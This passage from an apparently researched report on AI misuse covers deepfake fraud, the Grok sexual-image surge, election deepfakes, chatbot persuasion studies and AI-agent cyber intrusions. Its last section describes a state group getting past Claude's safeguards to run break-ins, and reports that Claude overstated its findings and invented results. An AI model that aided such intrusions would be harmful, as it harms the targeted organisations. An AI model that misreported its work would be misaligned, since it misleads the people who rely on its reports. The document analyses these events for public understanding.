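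When fakes are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 video calls about a payment is fake. An employee who judges 60% of fake calls and 60% of real calls correctly will miss 40% of the fakes and flag 40% of the real calls, so only about 1 in 670 of the employee's alarms will be right. If software judged 99% of each kind of call correctly, about 1 in 11 of its alarms would be right. A company could accept that rate if an alarm led to a quick phone call, but not if it blocked the payment.

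Signs of a fake also go out of date. The FBI describes job interviews in which the applicant's lips did not match the voice, or a cough could be heard but not seen. Hong Kong's police advise people to ask a caller to turn their head and answer test questions. Both checks would have exposed the recording that fooled Arup's employee. They are weaker against software that changes a live speaker's face and voice, because the person behind the fake can hear the request and respond.

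Questions about private matters are harder for a scammer to get past, as long as the answers are not on social media, because a more convincing fake does not help. The same is true of hanging up and calling back.

### Stopping the money

Hong Kong's police recommend calling back any relative or friend who asks for money in a video or audio message. The evidence for call-backs is mostly common sense and individual cases, not trials, and they help only when there is a real person to call. One victim Gallup interviewed was an accountant whose employer confirms payment details by phone before sending a transfer. She lost money to a fraudulent social media advertisement, where no such procedure applied.

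The evidence is better for acting quickly once money has left. When a victim reports a fraudulent transfer, the FBI can ask the receiving bank to freeze the account. In 2025 it did so in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million, or 58%. That rate is encouraging, but in these cases the victim noticed early and the FBI had enough detail to trace the transfer. The frozen money equals about 3% of all losses in the FBI's report.

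Freezing an account can also protect the next victim. In April 2025, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account, which the FBI recognised from the Missouri house purchase a month earlier. The receiving bank had already frozen the account after the first fraud, and the city's bank was able to recall the money.

Hong Kong applies the same idea more systematically. Under a scheme that began in 2023, police study payments into accounts that launder stolen money, identify victims who are still paying and persuade them to stop. According to the Hong Kong government, officers intervened in 4,060 cases in 2025 and intercepted HK$480 million (about $62 million), more than two and a half times as much as in 2024. That is probably around 6% of what fraudsters took in the city that year. The scheme has not reversed the rise in losses, which the police commissioner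 put at HK$1.85 billion for the first quarter of 2026, up HK$290 million on a year earlier, although the number of cases fell slightly (Shi, 2026, *HK scam losses soar as fraudsters prey on elderly, retirees*).

The FBI has a similar programme for cryptocurrency investors. Warnings matter more for them because no bank can recall a payment once it reaches a scammer's wallet. About three-quarters of AI-tagged losses involve cryptocurrency. In 2025, agents contacted 3,780 people who were being defrauded, 78% of whom did not know it. The FBI estimates that this saved them $226 million. That figure depends on a guess about how much more each person would have paid, but in some cases the benefit is clear. One woman, for example, was about to sell her house to invest $500,000. Agents also referred 38 people for suicide intervention.

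Banks can delay a suspicious payment to allow time for such a warning, and they have more reason to do so if they bear the loss. Since October 2024, Britain's Payment Systems Regulator has required banks to refund most individuals who are tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for accounts used to launder money. In the United States, by contrast, victims recovered nothing in two-thirds of the scams in Gallup's survey. A refund does not take the money back from the criminal, though. The British rule also excludes cryptocurrency payments and larger companies such as Arup.

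Police raids target the gangs themselves. The United States has only recently formed a strike force against the South-East Asian compounds, but it has worked with Indian police against fraudulent call centres for longer. Their joint operations led to about 175 arrests in 2025. In December, police raided a centre in Noida, near Delhi, whose operators had taken $48.7 million from more than 600 Americans. That is less than 2% of the $2.9 billion that victims lost in 2025 to the two frauds such call centres specialise in, fake technical support and fake government officials. Losses to fake officials nearly doubled that year. They might have risen further without the arrests, but at this rate the business is growing faster than police are closing call centres.

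## Sexual images made of real people without their consent

Making a fake sexual image of a classmate or colleague takes only a photograph and a website, whereas a fraudster needs a bank account and a victim who agrees to pay. In January 2026, users of the chatbot Grok made millions of sexualised images in under two weeks, many from photographs of real women who had not consented. The company behind Grok curbed this by changing the product, but other websites offer the same service, and most of the laws against them are new.

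### The Grok images

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok and also owned the social network X at the time. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that in late December 2025, X users began using a new feature to alter other people's photographs. They sent a request to Grok's public account, which made the image and posted it as a reply, often where the person in the photograph and people she knew could see it.

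On 31 December, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

Three teams estimated how many of Grok's images were sexual. Conger and her colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 of them, one to find images of women and the other to judge whether an image was sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the result to the 4.6 million that Grok made over 11 days, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized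 Images of Women and Minors* (2026) gives the third estimate.

| Team | Images examined | What the team counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | 65% | 3.0 million |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% | None given |

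The estimates of 1.8 and 3.0 million probably differ because the teams counted different things. With a sample of 20,000, chance would move CCDH's total by only about 1%. Its estimate for children is less precise because it is based on only 101 sexualised images of children found in the sample. That count gives a total of about 23,000, with a plausible range of 19,000 to 28,000.

All of these definitions include images of invented people and of people who didn't object. CCDH's definition, for example, would count Musk's own picture and an invented character in a swimsuit. So fewer than 3 million of these images showed real people without their consent, though nobody knows how many fewer. But the totals leave out everything users made in private on Grok's separate app and website.

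For comparison, Conger and her colleagues cite one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The two numbers show how much a mainstream platform adds to the volume, but they don't measure the same harm, because videos on a specialist forum are not equivalent to swimwear pictures on X.

### What X changed

On 8 January, X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users, which cut the number of images significantly. About a week later, X said that nobody could use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) describes a narrower promise, to stop "undressing" people where the law forbids it. Conger and colleagues found that by 22 January the account was ignoring most requests for bikini pictures, although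 it still produced somewhat milder images. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's app or website.

These changes came within two weeks of the surge, far sooner than any regulator could have finished a case. They were quick because one company ran the model and could change it for every user at once. Their effect is harder to judge, because a craze that spread after one celebrity's post might have faded anyway.

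The problem continued after January. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok's platform still hosted such images. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites an undated Reuters investigation in which Grok still made sexualised images after users said the people in them had not consented.

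X could have foreseen the risk, because EU law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), none of the three reports X had published mentioned Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. X also had a commercial reason to hesitate to act. On 6 January, its head of product announced the highest engagement in the platform's history, though he did not mention the images.

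### What regulators did

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). The European Commission and Britain's data protection authority opened their own investigations on 26 January and 3 February.

The UK's Online Safety Act mainly covers content that users share with each other or find through a search. An image that a chatbot makes for one person in private usually falls outside the Act unless it is pornographic, in which case the service's main duty is to check the user's age. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images on the standalone Grok service, which X's changes had not affected either.

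Eleven months after the surge, neither Ofcom nor the Commission has ruled on whether X broke the law. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated in October, the regulator is now concentrating on illegal content and could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Vergnolle wrote on 3 December that the Commission's case was a test of whether Europe needs new rules or should enforce the ones it has. The argument for enforcing existing rules is strong for X, which EU law already covered, but weaker for Britain, where existing law did not cover the private chatbot, and for small websites that have never filed a risk report.

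### Who the victims are

Most victims are women and girls. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) states that 19 of 20 popular "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, specialise in images of women. In the Grok images that AI Forensics examined, 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women.

Surveys give a better idea of how many people are affected. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries. About 2.2% said they had been victims, and 1.8% admitted doing it to someone else. The rate seems to be higher among young people. When the child-protection charity Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), about 6% said they had been victims and one in eight knew somebody who had. Both surveys predate the Grok surge and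 miss people who don't know that an image of them exists.

In Umbach's survey, nearly as many people admitted to the act as reported being victims of it. The offenders seem to be numerous and ordinary, unlike in fraud, where a few gangs can each defraud thousands of people. That fits with how little the act requires. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, notes that the first few images are typically free, signing up takes only an email address, and even children can use the tools. Before such tools existed, making a convincing fake took some skill at photo editing, so AI supplies nearly all of the ability for most of these offenders.

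Politicians are easy targets because their portraits are public. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them to sexual deepfakes. Of those 50, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the parliament. Only eight of the 50, all women (about 3% of the women in the parliament), appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Another 22 were listed on pages that put a link to a nudify tool beside their biography or portrait, and many of the remaining matches were search results whose content may have disappeared or never existed.

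A forecast that counts only deaths or money would miss nearly all of this harm. The victim loses no money, and few cases end in a death that anyone could attribute to the image. Victims suffer humiliation and fear about who has seen the picture, and some withdraw from school, work or public life. Nobody can recall a picture that other people have saved, whereas a bank can sometimes freeze a stolen payment and return it. The number of images is also a poor measure of harm, because one picture that circulates in a victim's school may hurt her more than a thousand that nobody looks at.

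### Removing images and prosecuting users

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the platforms' duties. Britain now also has a 48-hour rule, according to Shultz and colleagues, while EU law sets no fixed deadline.

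A 48-hour removal deadline helps victims whose requests a platform would otherwise ignore. But a victim first has to find the image, and people can copy it before the platform removes it. Removal also works poorly when images are posted very quickly. At the rate CCDH estimated for January, Grok would have posted about 550,000 more sexualised images in those 48 hours.

Many of those images may not have qualified for removal anyway. The American law covers nudity and sexually explicit conduct, so it often won't cover a fake picture of a woman in a bikini, however degrading she finds it.

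Since 6 February 2026, it has been a crime in Britain to create such an intimate image of another person without their consent, or to ask for one, even if the image is never shared. People who asked Grok's public account for these images left evidence that anyone could read. Police will find it much harder to detect people who use a private app or their own computer. There are also so many offenders that prosecutors can pursue only a small share of them.

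### Banning the tools

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. General-purpose image generators may stay on the market if they have adequate safeguards, such as request filters or abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

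Nine of the ten most-visited nudify websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban began, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). The ten sites drew more than 38 million visits in October, including 6.3 million from the EU. Mantzarlis and his co-author tested ten sites with an AI-generated portrait, to avoid using a real person. None rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. The sites mostly ask users to tick a box confirming consent. The test cannot prove that the sites would accept a photograph of a real person who had refused consent, but a tick-box would not prevent someone from uploading one.

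One day is too short a time to judge the ban. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the only site that seemed to have gone offline was under Estonian law. This suggests that the ban will work best on operators within reach of a European authority, but many are offshore.

Regulators can still put pressure on the companies that offshore sites depend on. Mantzarlis found that the sites relied on mainstream firms such as Cloudflare and Google, and that Meta had carried advertisements for the platform behind one of them. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of these tools. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found dozens of nudify apps in Apple's and Google's app stores, and both companies removed some of them after it complained. Removing an app makes people less likely to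 come across the tool, but it does not affect websites. Cutting off the sites' hosting, payments and advertising would probably do more, because they are run for profit.

### Open-weight image models

Changes at X could not affect models that other people run. At least two of the sites Mantzarlis tested sent users' photographs to a model they labelled as an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded.

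Shultz and colleagues want the EU's rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models. AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, warns that making the original developers liable for everything others do with their models would stifle open research and leave the market to a few large corporations. The EU's rules reflect that concern. They make anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, responsible for the result as if it were a new system.

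The ban lets regulators fine a business that runs a modified model behind a website. It does little about a person who runs one at home, because it is aimed at those who sell a system or make it available to others. The victim may not learn of the image until someone shows it to her.

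## Fake audio and video in elections

Election deepfakes are aimed at the people who see or hear them, whereas sexual deepfakes harm the people they show. An election deepfake can change a result only if it changes enough votes or keeps enough voters at home. Such fakes are now routine, and American campaigns and their allies had spent at least $137 million on AI-made advertisements by mid-October 2026. Nobody has shown that a deepfake decided a national election, although a small effect would be very hard to detect. In experiments, chatbots that argue with voters have changed opinions more than political advertising usually does.

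### Slovakia, 2023

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, an audio recording spread on Facebook and Telegram. In it, two voices sounding like Michal Šimečka, who led the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová discussed how to rig the vote, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both immediately said it was fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. But Slovak law restricts campaigning in the last 48 hours before an election, which made a rebuttal harder, and Facebook's rules on manipulated media at the time covered video but not audio. Nobody has publicly established who made the recording or reliably counted how many people heard it.

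Progressive Slovakia came second with 18.0% of the vote, behind Robert Fico's party Smer with 22.9%. Commentators soon described this as the first election swung by a deepfake, partly because exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia ahead. The gap between the exit polls and the result doesn't support that claim, because exit polls are taken from people who have already voted and would also have reflected any votes that the recording changed.

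The size of the gap also weakens the theory. About 2.5% of all voters would have had to switch from Smer to Progressive Slovakia to erase it. If a third of voters heard the recording, it would have had to move about 7% of them from Progressive Slovakia to Smer to decide the election, a huge effect for a single clip that its targets had already denied. De Nadal and Jančárik argue in *Beyond the Deepfake Hype* (2024) that the recording cannot explain the result by itself and that Slovakia's low trust in institutions and long exposure to disinformation matter more.

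### The Biden robocall, 2024

The New Hampshire case is much better documented because investigators found the person responsible. Two days before the state's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got an automated call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told Democrats to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, commissioned the call. The magician who made the audio for him said it took less than 20 minutes and cost about a dollar.

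The state's attorney general estimated that 5,000 to 25,000 calls went out. Biden won by about 55,000 votes as a write-in candidate, so the call could not have changed the winner even if every recipient had been a Biden voter who stayed at home. It may still have kept some people from voting, but nobody has measured how many.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, fined Kramer $6 million. Lingo Telecom, the company that carried the calls, settled for $1 million. The FCC also ruled that AI-made voices count as "artificial" under an existing robocall law, so callers need the recipient's consent to use them.

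In the criminal case, however, a jury acquitted Kramer in June 2025 of all 22 charges, half for voter suppression and half for impersonating a candidate. His lawyers argued that the primary was not a real election because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it, and that Biden was not a declared candidate. Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about AI. The verdict shows that a prosecution can fail even with a known culprit and a recording of the act, though it doesn't establish that such calls are legal elsewhere.

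### Candidates' fakes of each other, 2025

A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin on Facebook showed the left-wing candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. It imitated the national broadcaster RTÉ, including its presenters. Tens of thousands of people probably saw it before Meta, Facebook's owner, removed it hours later. Connolly won with 63% of the vote, more than twice her nearest rival's share. As in New Hampshire, the faker tried to convince supporters that there was no point in voting, a tactic that can work even if voters believe the lie for only a day or two.

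Other fakes that year came from candidates themselves. Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) describes how John Reid, the Republican candidate for lieutenant governor of Virginia, debated an AI version of his opponent Ghazala Hashmi after she turned down his invitations. In New York, the former governor Andrew Cuomo posted a deepfake advertisement attacking a rival for mayor, then deleted it. The Nightly's *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us* reports that three men in a school board race near Columbus, Ohio, published AI-made clips of their three female opponents saying outrageous things. All five candidates who used these fakes lost, but five cases are far too few to show that deepfakes backfire, and trailing candidates may be more willing to try them.

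### The midterms of November 2026

By 2026, deepfakes had become an ordinary campaign tool in the United States. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, keeps the best count. Its staff look for AI disclaimers, follow press reports and flag suspicious visuals. They take the spending on each advertisement from the tracking firm AdImpact. The project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* gives the May figures, and its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) gives the September figures. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) gives the October figures.

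| Running total in 2026 | AI-made advertisements | Spending | From the Republican side | With an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | 70% | 48% |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 31% |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | Most | Not given |

The equivalent spending in the 2024 cycle was $50,000, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). All of these totals are too low, because an advertisement that uses AI discreetly and has no disclaimer is easy to miss. As the numbers grew, the share of advertisements in which campaigns disclosed their use of AI fell by about a third between May and September.

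Even so, AI-made advertisements were a small part of the campaign. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, cites an AdImpact estimate of more than $10 billion for all political advertising, which puts the identified AI share at little more than 1%. Most of the $137 million paid for airtime that the sponsors might otherwise have filled with ordinary attack advertisements, so AI's contribution is the difference the fake scenes made compared with those advertisements.

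The 220 advertisements are not all misuses, because some would fool nobody. One for Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, showed the Tooth Fairy running out of money. Others showed real politicians in realistic scenes that never happened. In Michigan, an outside group showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed playing a board game with cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". The group defended the scene as based on public statements by him and people around him. In Georgia, a Republican group showed Senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments, to mock his reported campaign spending on hair and make-up.

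The Texas Senate race had the hardest case to classify. The campaign of Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate, used fake video to show his opponent, James Talarico, rewriting the Book of Genesis and later drawing on a Bible in crayon. Dale Leal notes that the script used remarks Talarico had really made, but in an implausible setting. A viewer may realize that the crayon scene is fake and still believe that Talarico said all of it in that tone.

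None of the published research measures how many votes these advertisements changed. Republicans paid for most of the fakes, but Ossoff won re-election (Maurer 2026, *Democrats hold Georgia Senate seat as Ossoff defeats Collins*) and his party won the Senate (CBS News, *2026 Senate midterm election results as Democrats win control*). These results rule out an overwhelming effect but little else, because Ossoff might have won by more without the fakes and the president's party usually does badly in midterms. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* argues there is growing evidence that such advertisements hurt the candidates they are meant to help, which is plausible given how little Americans trust AI.

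Rumours that did not need AI also spread. Deccan Chronicle's *US Midterm Polls* (2026) reports that a ballot scanner broke down in Westchester County, New York, on election day, and people online responded with baseless theories of vote suppression. In Fulton County, Georgia, voters reported false text messages about changes to polling places.

### What researchers counted after 2024

In 2024, about half the world's population lived in countries holding elections, and researchers later found far fewer deceptive deepfakes than many people had expected. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed cases from a database kept by the magazine *Wired* and found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. Some of those 39 were satire, and in others candidates had used AI openly, for example to speak to voters in another language. For most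 of the deceptive ones, they judged that somebody could have made an equally misleading fake cheaply without AI, using an actor, an editing program or a real clip with a false caption.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, counted 16 viral AI-made items in the 2024 British general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. According to VICE, the institute found almost no evidence that AI had affected the results. The institute had earlier found signs of AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections since the start of 2023.

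In the United States, experts told PolitiFact that the AI-made claims with the most traction supported stories already in circulation. For example, Donald Trump and JD Vance told a national audience the false story that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets, and people then posted large numbers of AI images on that theme.

These counts are good evidence against the idea that deepfakes transformed the 2024 elections, but weaker evidence about harm. The *Wired* database contains cases that journalists noticed, which excludes fakes in private message groups, and the number of viral items is a poor measure of their effect. The counts also predate the surge in American advertising. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument still applies to much of that advertising, because campaigns could always hire an actor to play an opponent, although they could not cheaply make the actor look exactly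 like the opponent.

Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024, after the little-known nationalist Călin Georgescu came first. The intelligence reports that prompted the ruling mainly described coordinated TikTok accounts and undeclared payments to influencers. Fake video of candidates played little part, so the election does not belong in the lists of elections damaged by deepfakes where it often appears.

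### Persuasion by conversation

In December 2025, *Science* and *Nature* published the largest experiments so far on whether chatbots can change political opinions. For the *Science* paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, and most then discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Afterwards they rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues.

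A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, moved opinions about 40% more than a written message by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained. The most persuasive set-up the researchers could build moved people by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points among those initially opposed.

Persuasiveness came mainly from the number of factual claims. Models were most persuasive after further training that rewarded persuasive replies, or when told to fill the conversation with information. Tailoring the arguments to the participant's personal details added less than one point, whereas personal details clearly help in phishing. The more persuasive models were also less accurate. Telling GPT-4o to focus on information reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%, and in the most persuasive set-up, almost 30% of claims were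 inaccurate. These results don't show that false claims made the models more persuasive, because a model that has to produce many facts may run out of accurate ones.

*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested how well chatbots could persuade voters in real elections. The participants were 2,306 Americans, studied before the 2024 presidential election, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the effects were around 10 points. The chatbots persuaded mostly with polite, factual arguments, but those supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

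People can move along the scale without changing their vote. A committed Trump voter who warms to Harris from 10 to 14 still votes for Trump. Even so, the American effect was several times larger than that of a typical television advertisement. *The Small Effects of Political Advertising* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 advertisements on 34,000 people and found that watching one changed vote choice by 0.7 percentage points on average, too little to distinguish from zero.

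Chatbot conversations may therefore matter more than fake videos. A chatbot can answer the particular objection that keeps a voter from agreeing, while a video presents the same claim to everyone. A chatbot can also persuade without faking an event, so fact-checkers have no forgery to expose and laws against deepfakes don't apply.

The main limit on chatbot persuasion is that few voters seek out a political argument with a chatbot, whereas participants in both experiments were paid to talk to one. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. It also describes an analysis by Jonathan Nagler of New York University, who found that people mostly asked for facts and seldom for advice on whom to support.

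If that 8% used a slanted chatbot and it changed the votes of one in 20 of them, a generous assumption, it would shift roughly 0.4% of all votes. A television advertisement that reached 60% of voters and had the average effect found by Coppock and colleagues would shift about the same share. The balance could change quickly if more people ask chatbots about elections. In a survey of American voters that Xinhua cites, one in five planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and twice as many had already received election details through an AI search summary. Campaign advisers now sell services that track chatbots' answers to voters about a candidate and suggest ways to influence those answers.

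Persuasion becomes misuse when a campaign or government knowingly uses it to mislead people or hides who is behind it. An honest chatbot that changes someone's mind with true facts harms nobody. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes a recent case in which the source was hidden, though no fake video was involved. Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write articles in their names, then tried to place almost 100 of the articles in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Some outlets published them before OpenAI intervened.

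### Why the measured effects may be too low

A fake can decide a close race even if its effect is too small for polls to detect. If 40% of voters see it and a net 1% of them switch from one candidate to the other, the gap between the two moves by 0.8 percentage points, enough to reverse a result closer than that. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points on each candidate's share, so it would not reliably show a shift this small.

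This argument is sound, and it gets stronger as the number of races grows. For example, if 20 very close races each had a hypothetical 5% chance of a deepfake changing the winner, and the races were independent, the chance of at least one changed result would be 64%. Over many elections, a deepfake will probably decide a contest somewhere, most likely a local one, without anyone being able to prove it. But rain, a clumsy interview or an ordinary attack ad will probably decide one too, and the argument gives no reason to think that deepfakes matter more than these.

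A fake released late should be more effective because opponents have less time to answer it. The fakes in Slovakia, New Hampshire and Ireland all appeared in the last few days before the vote. In the two cases with wide margins, the timing did not change the winner. The most worrying late fakes are lies about whether or when to vote, since a correction that arrives after the vote is useless to someone who stayed at home. Election officials can prepare by telling voters in advance where to check such claims.

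A fake may also affect people who know that it is fake. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), a researcher says that someone who sees a public figure doing something bad might keep the negative feelings afterwards. If so, studies that measure only whether people believe a clip will understate its effect. Experiments that measure support for the candidate would detect this effect, and researchers could run them on the 2026 advertisements.

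Deepfakes also let politicians dismiss real evidence as fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. In August 2024, Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Harris rally was AI-made. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the idea on more than 15,000 Americans. They found that politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when people had seen it on video. However, their data come from 2020 to 2022, when realistic fake video was rare, and people who have since watched dozens of deepfake advertisements may find the excuse easier to believe. Axios reports a related worry that voters will tire of checking and assume that everything is fake. This loss of trust seems the best reason to think that the harm exceeds what researchers have measured, because it builds up over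 many fakes and no study of a single clip would detect it.

### Labels and proof of origin

People do little better than chance at spotting deepfakes, and voters cannot rely on chatbots to do it for them. When the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots in 2026, Ahmed and colleagues found that the chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even those they had generated themselves.

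A disclaimer helps only if viewers notice it in time. In Paxton's advertisement, the notice appeared after 20 seconds. In another deepfake of Talarico, the words "AI-generated" were in small, easily missed type in a corner, according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. The advertisement against El-Sayed had both a written and a spoken notice. But viewers can't learn which part of an advertisement is false from a notice that AI created it "in whole or in part".

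Provenance standards are meant to attach a record of a file's history to the file itself. Under C2PA, the most widely adopted standard, a camera or editing program records how it made or changed the file, computes a short digital fingerprint of the content, and signs the record and fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature against a public certificate. If someone later alters the content, the fingerprint no longer matches.

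A signed record can show where a file came from, but a video that has one can still be staged or misleading. The record is also easily lost, because screenshots don't carry it and many platforms strip it when users upload a file. Watermarks, faint patterns that an AI model adds to the pixels or sound, survive copying better, but someone who runs an open-weight model can usually leave them out. A missing record doesn't show whether a file is fake, because most genuine files don't have one either.

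For these reasons, provenance will do little to stop an anonymous faker, but it is more useful for defending real footage. A news agency that signs its recordings when it makes them can later show that a politician's embarrassing remark is authentic, which weakens the liar's dividend.

### State laws and the courts

No federal law specifically covers AI in political advertising. By October 2026, according to Solender, four states prohibited some uses of deepfakes in political advertisements and another 27 required some form of disclosure. Georgia required none, so the group that attacked Ossoff did not have to disclose its use of AI. Disclosure rules also have to be enforced, and in New York, Democrats asked election officials to investigate an advertisement by the Republican campaign for governor that allegedly lacked a disclosure notice, Axios reported.

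Outright bans have conflicted with the First Amendment, which protects even false political speech in most circumstances. California passed two laws in 2024, after Elon Musk shared a parody of a Harris campaign video that used a clone of her voice. One law banned materially deceptive deepfakes of candidates around elections, and the other made large platforms remove or label them. Christopher Kohls, who made the parody, sued, and a federal judge struck down both laws in August 2025. The judge held that the ban restricted too much protected speech, and that the platform rule conflicted with a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

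Minnesota's ban has lasted longer. Kohls and a state legislator asked a federal appeals court to suspend it, but the court refused in 2025 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the ban was constitutional. X has challenged the ban separately.

Disclosure rules are easier to defend in court because they leave the speaker free to publish, although a judge may object if the notice is so large that it spoils a joke. Laws against deceiving people about how, when or whether to vote are also easier to defend, because they target a narrow kind of lie that does obvious harm. The FCC could fine Kramer because telephone law already restricted artificial voices and false caller identification, whatever the message. No comparable rule covers a video that a campaign posts under its own name, which is how most of the deepfakes of 2026 reached voters.

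## Break-ins carried out with AI agents

An intruder can break into a computer system without deceiving anyone, by using a software flaw or an exposed password, whereas phishing, fraud and propaganda all depend on deception. AI agents now do much of the work of breaking in for spies and criminals, and in tests the best agents can take over a simulated company network without human help. British officials have seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but there is still no good measure of how much extra damage AI has done.

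### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using its Claude coding agent to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The attackers had evaded Claude's safeguards for long enough to launch the campaign. Anthropic banned their accounts over the ten days after it noticed the activity.

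A person chose each target. AI agents then surveyed its systems, found weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. People approved the main steps, such as the break-in and the final choice of what to steal. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. The attackers mostly used free, standard security-testing tools, so AI helped them more by doing the work than by providing new techniques.

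Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. That figure doesn't measure uplift, because humans made the key decisions and had built the software that coordinated the agents. A state-sponsored group could probably have broken into some of these organisations without AI, given more staff and time. AI probably enabled a few people to attack many targets at once.

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. For example, it claimed to have passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic saw as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

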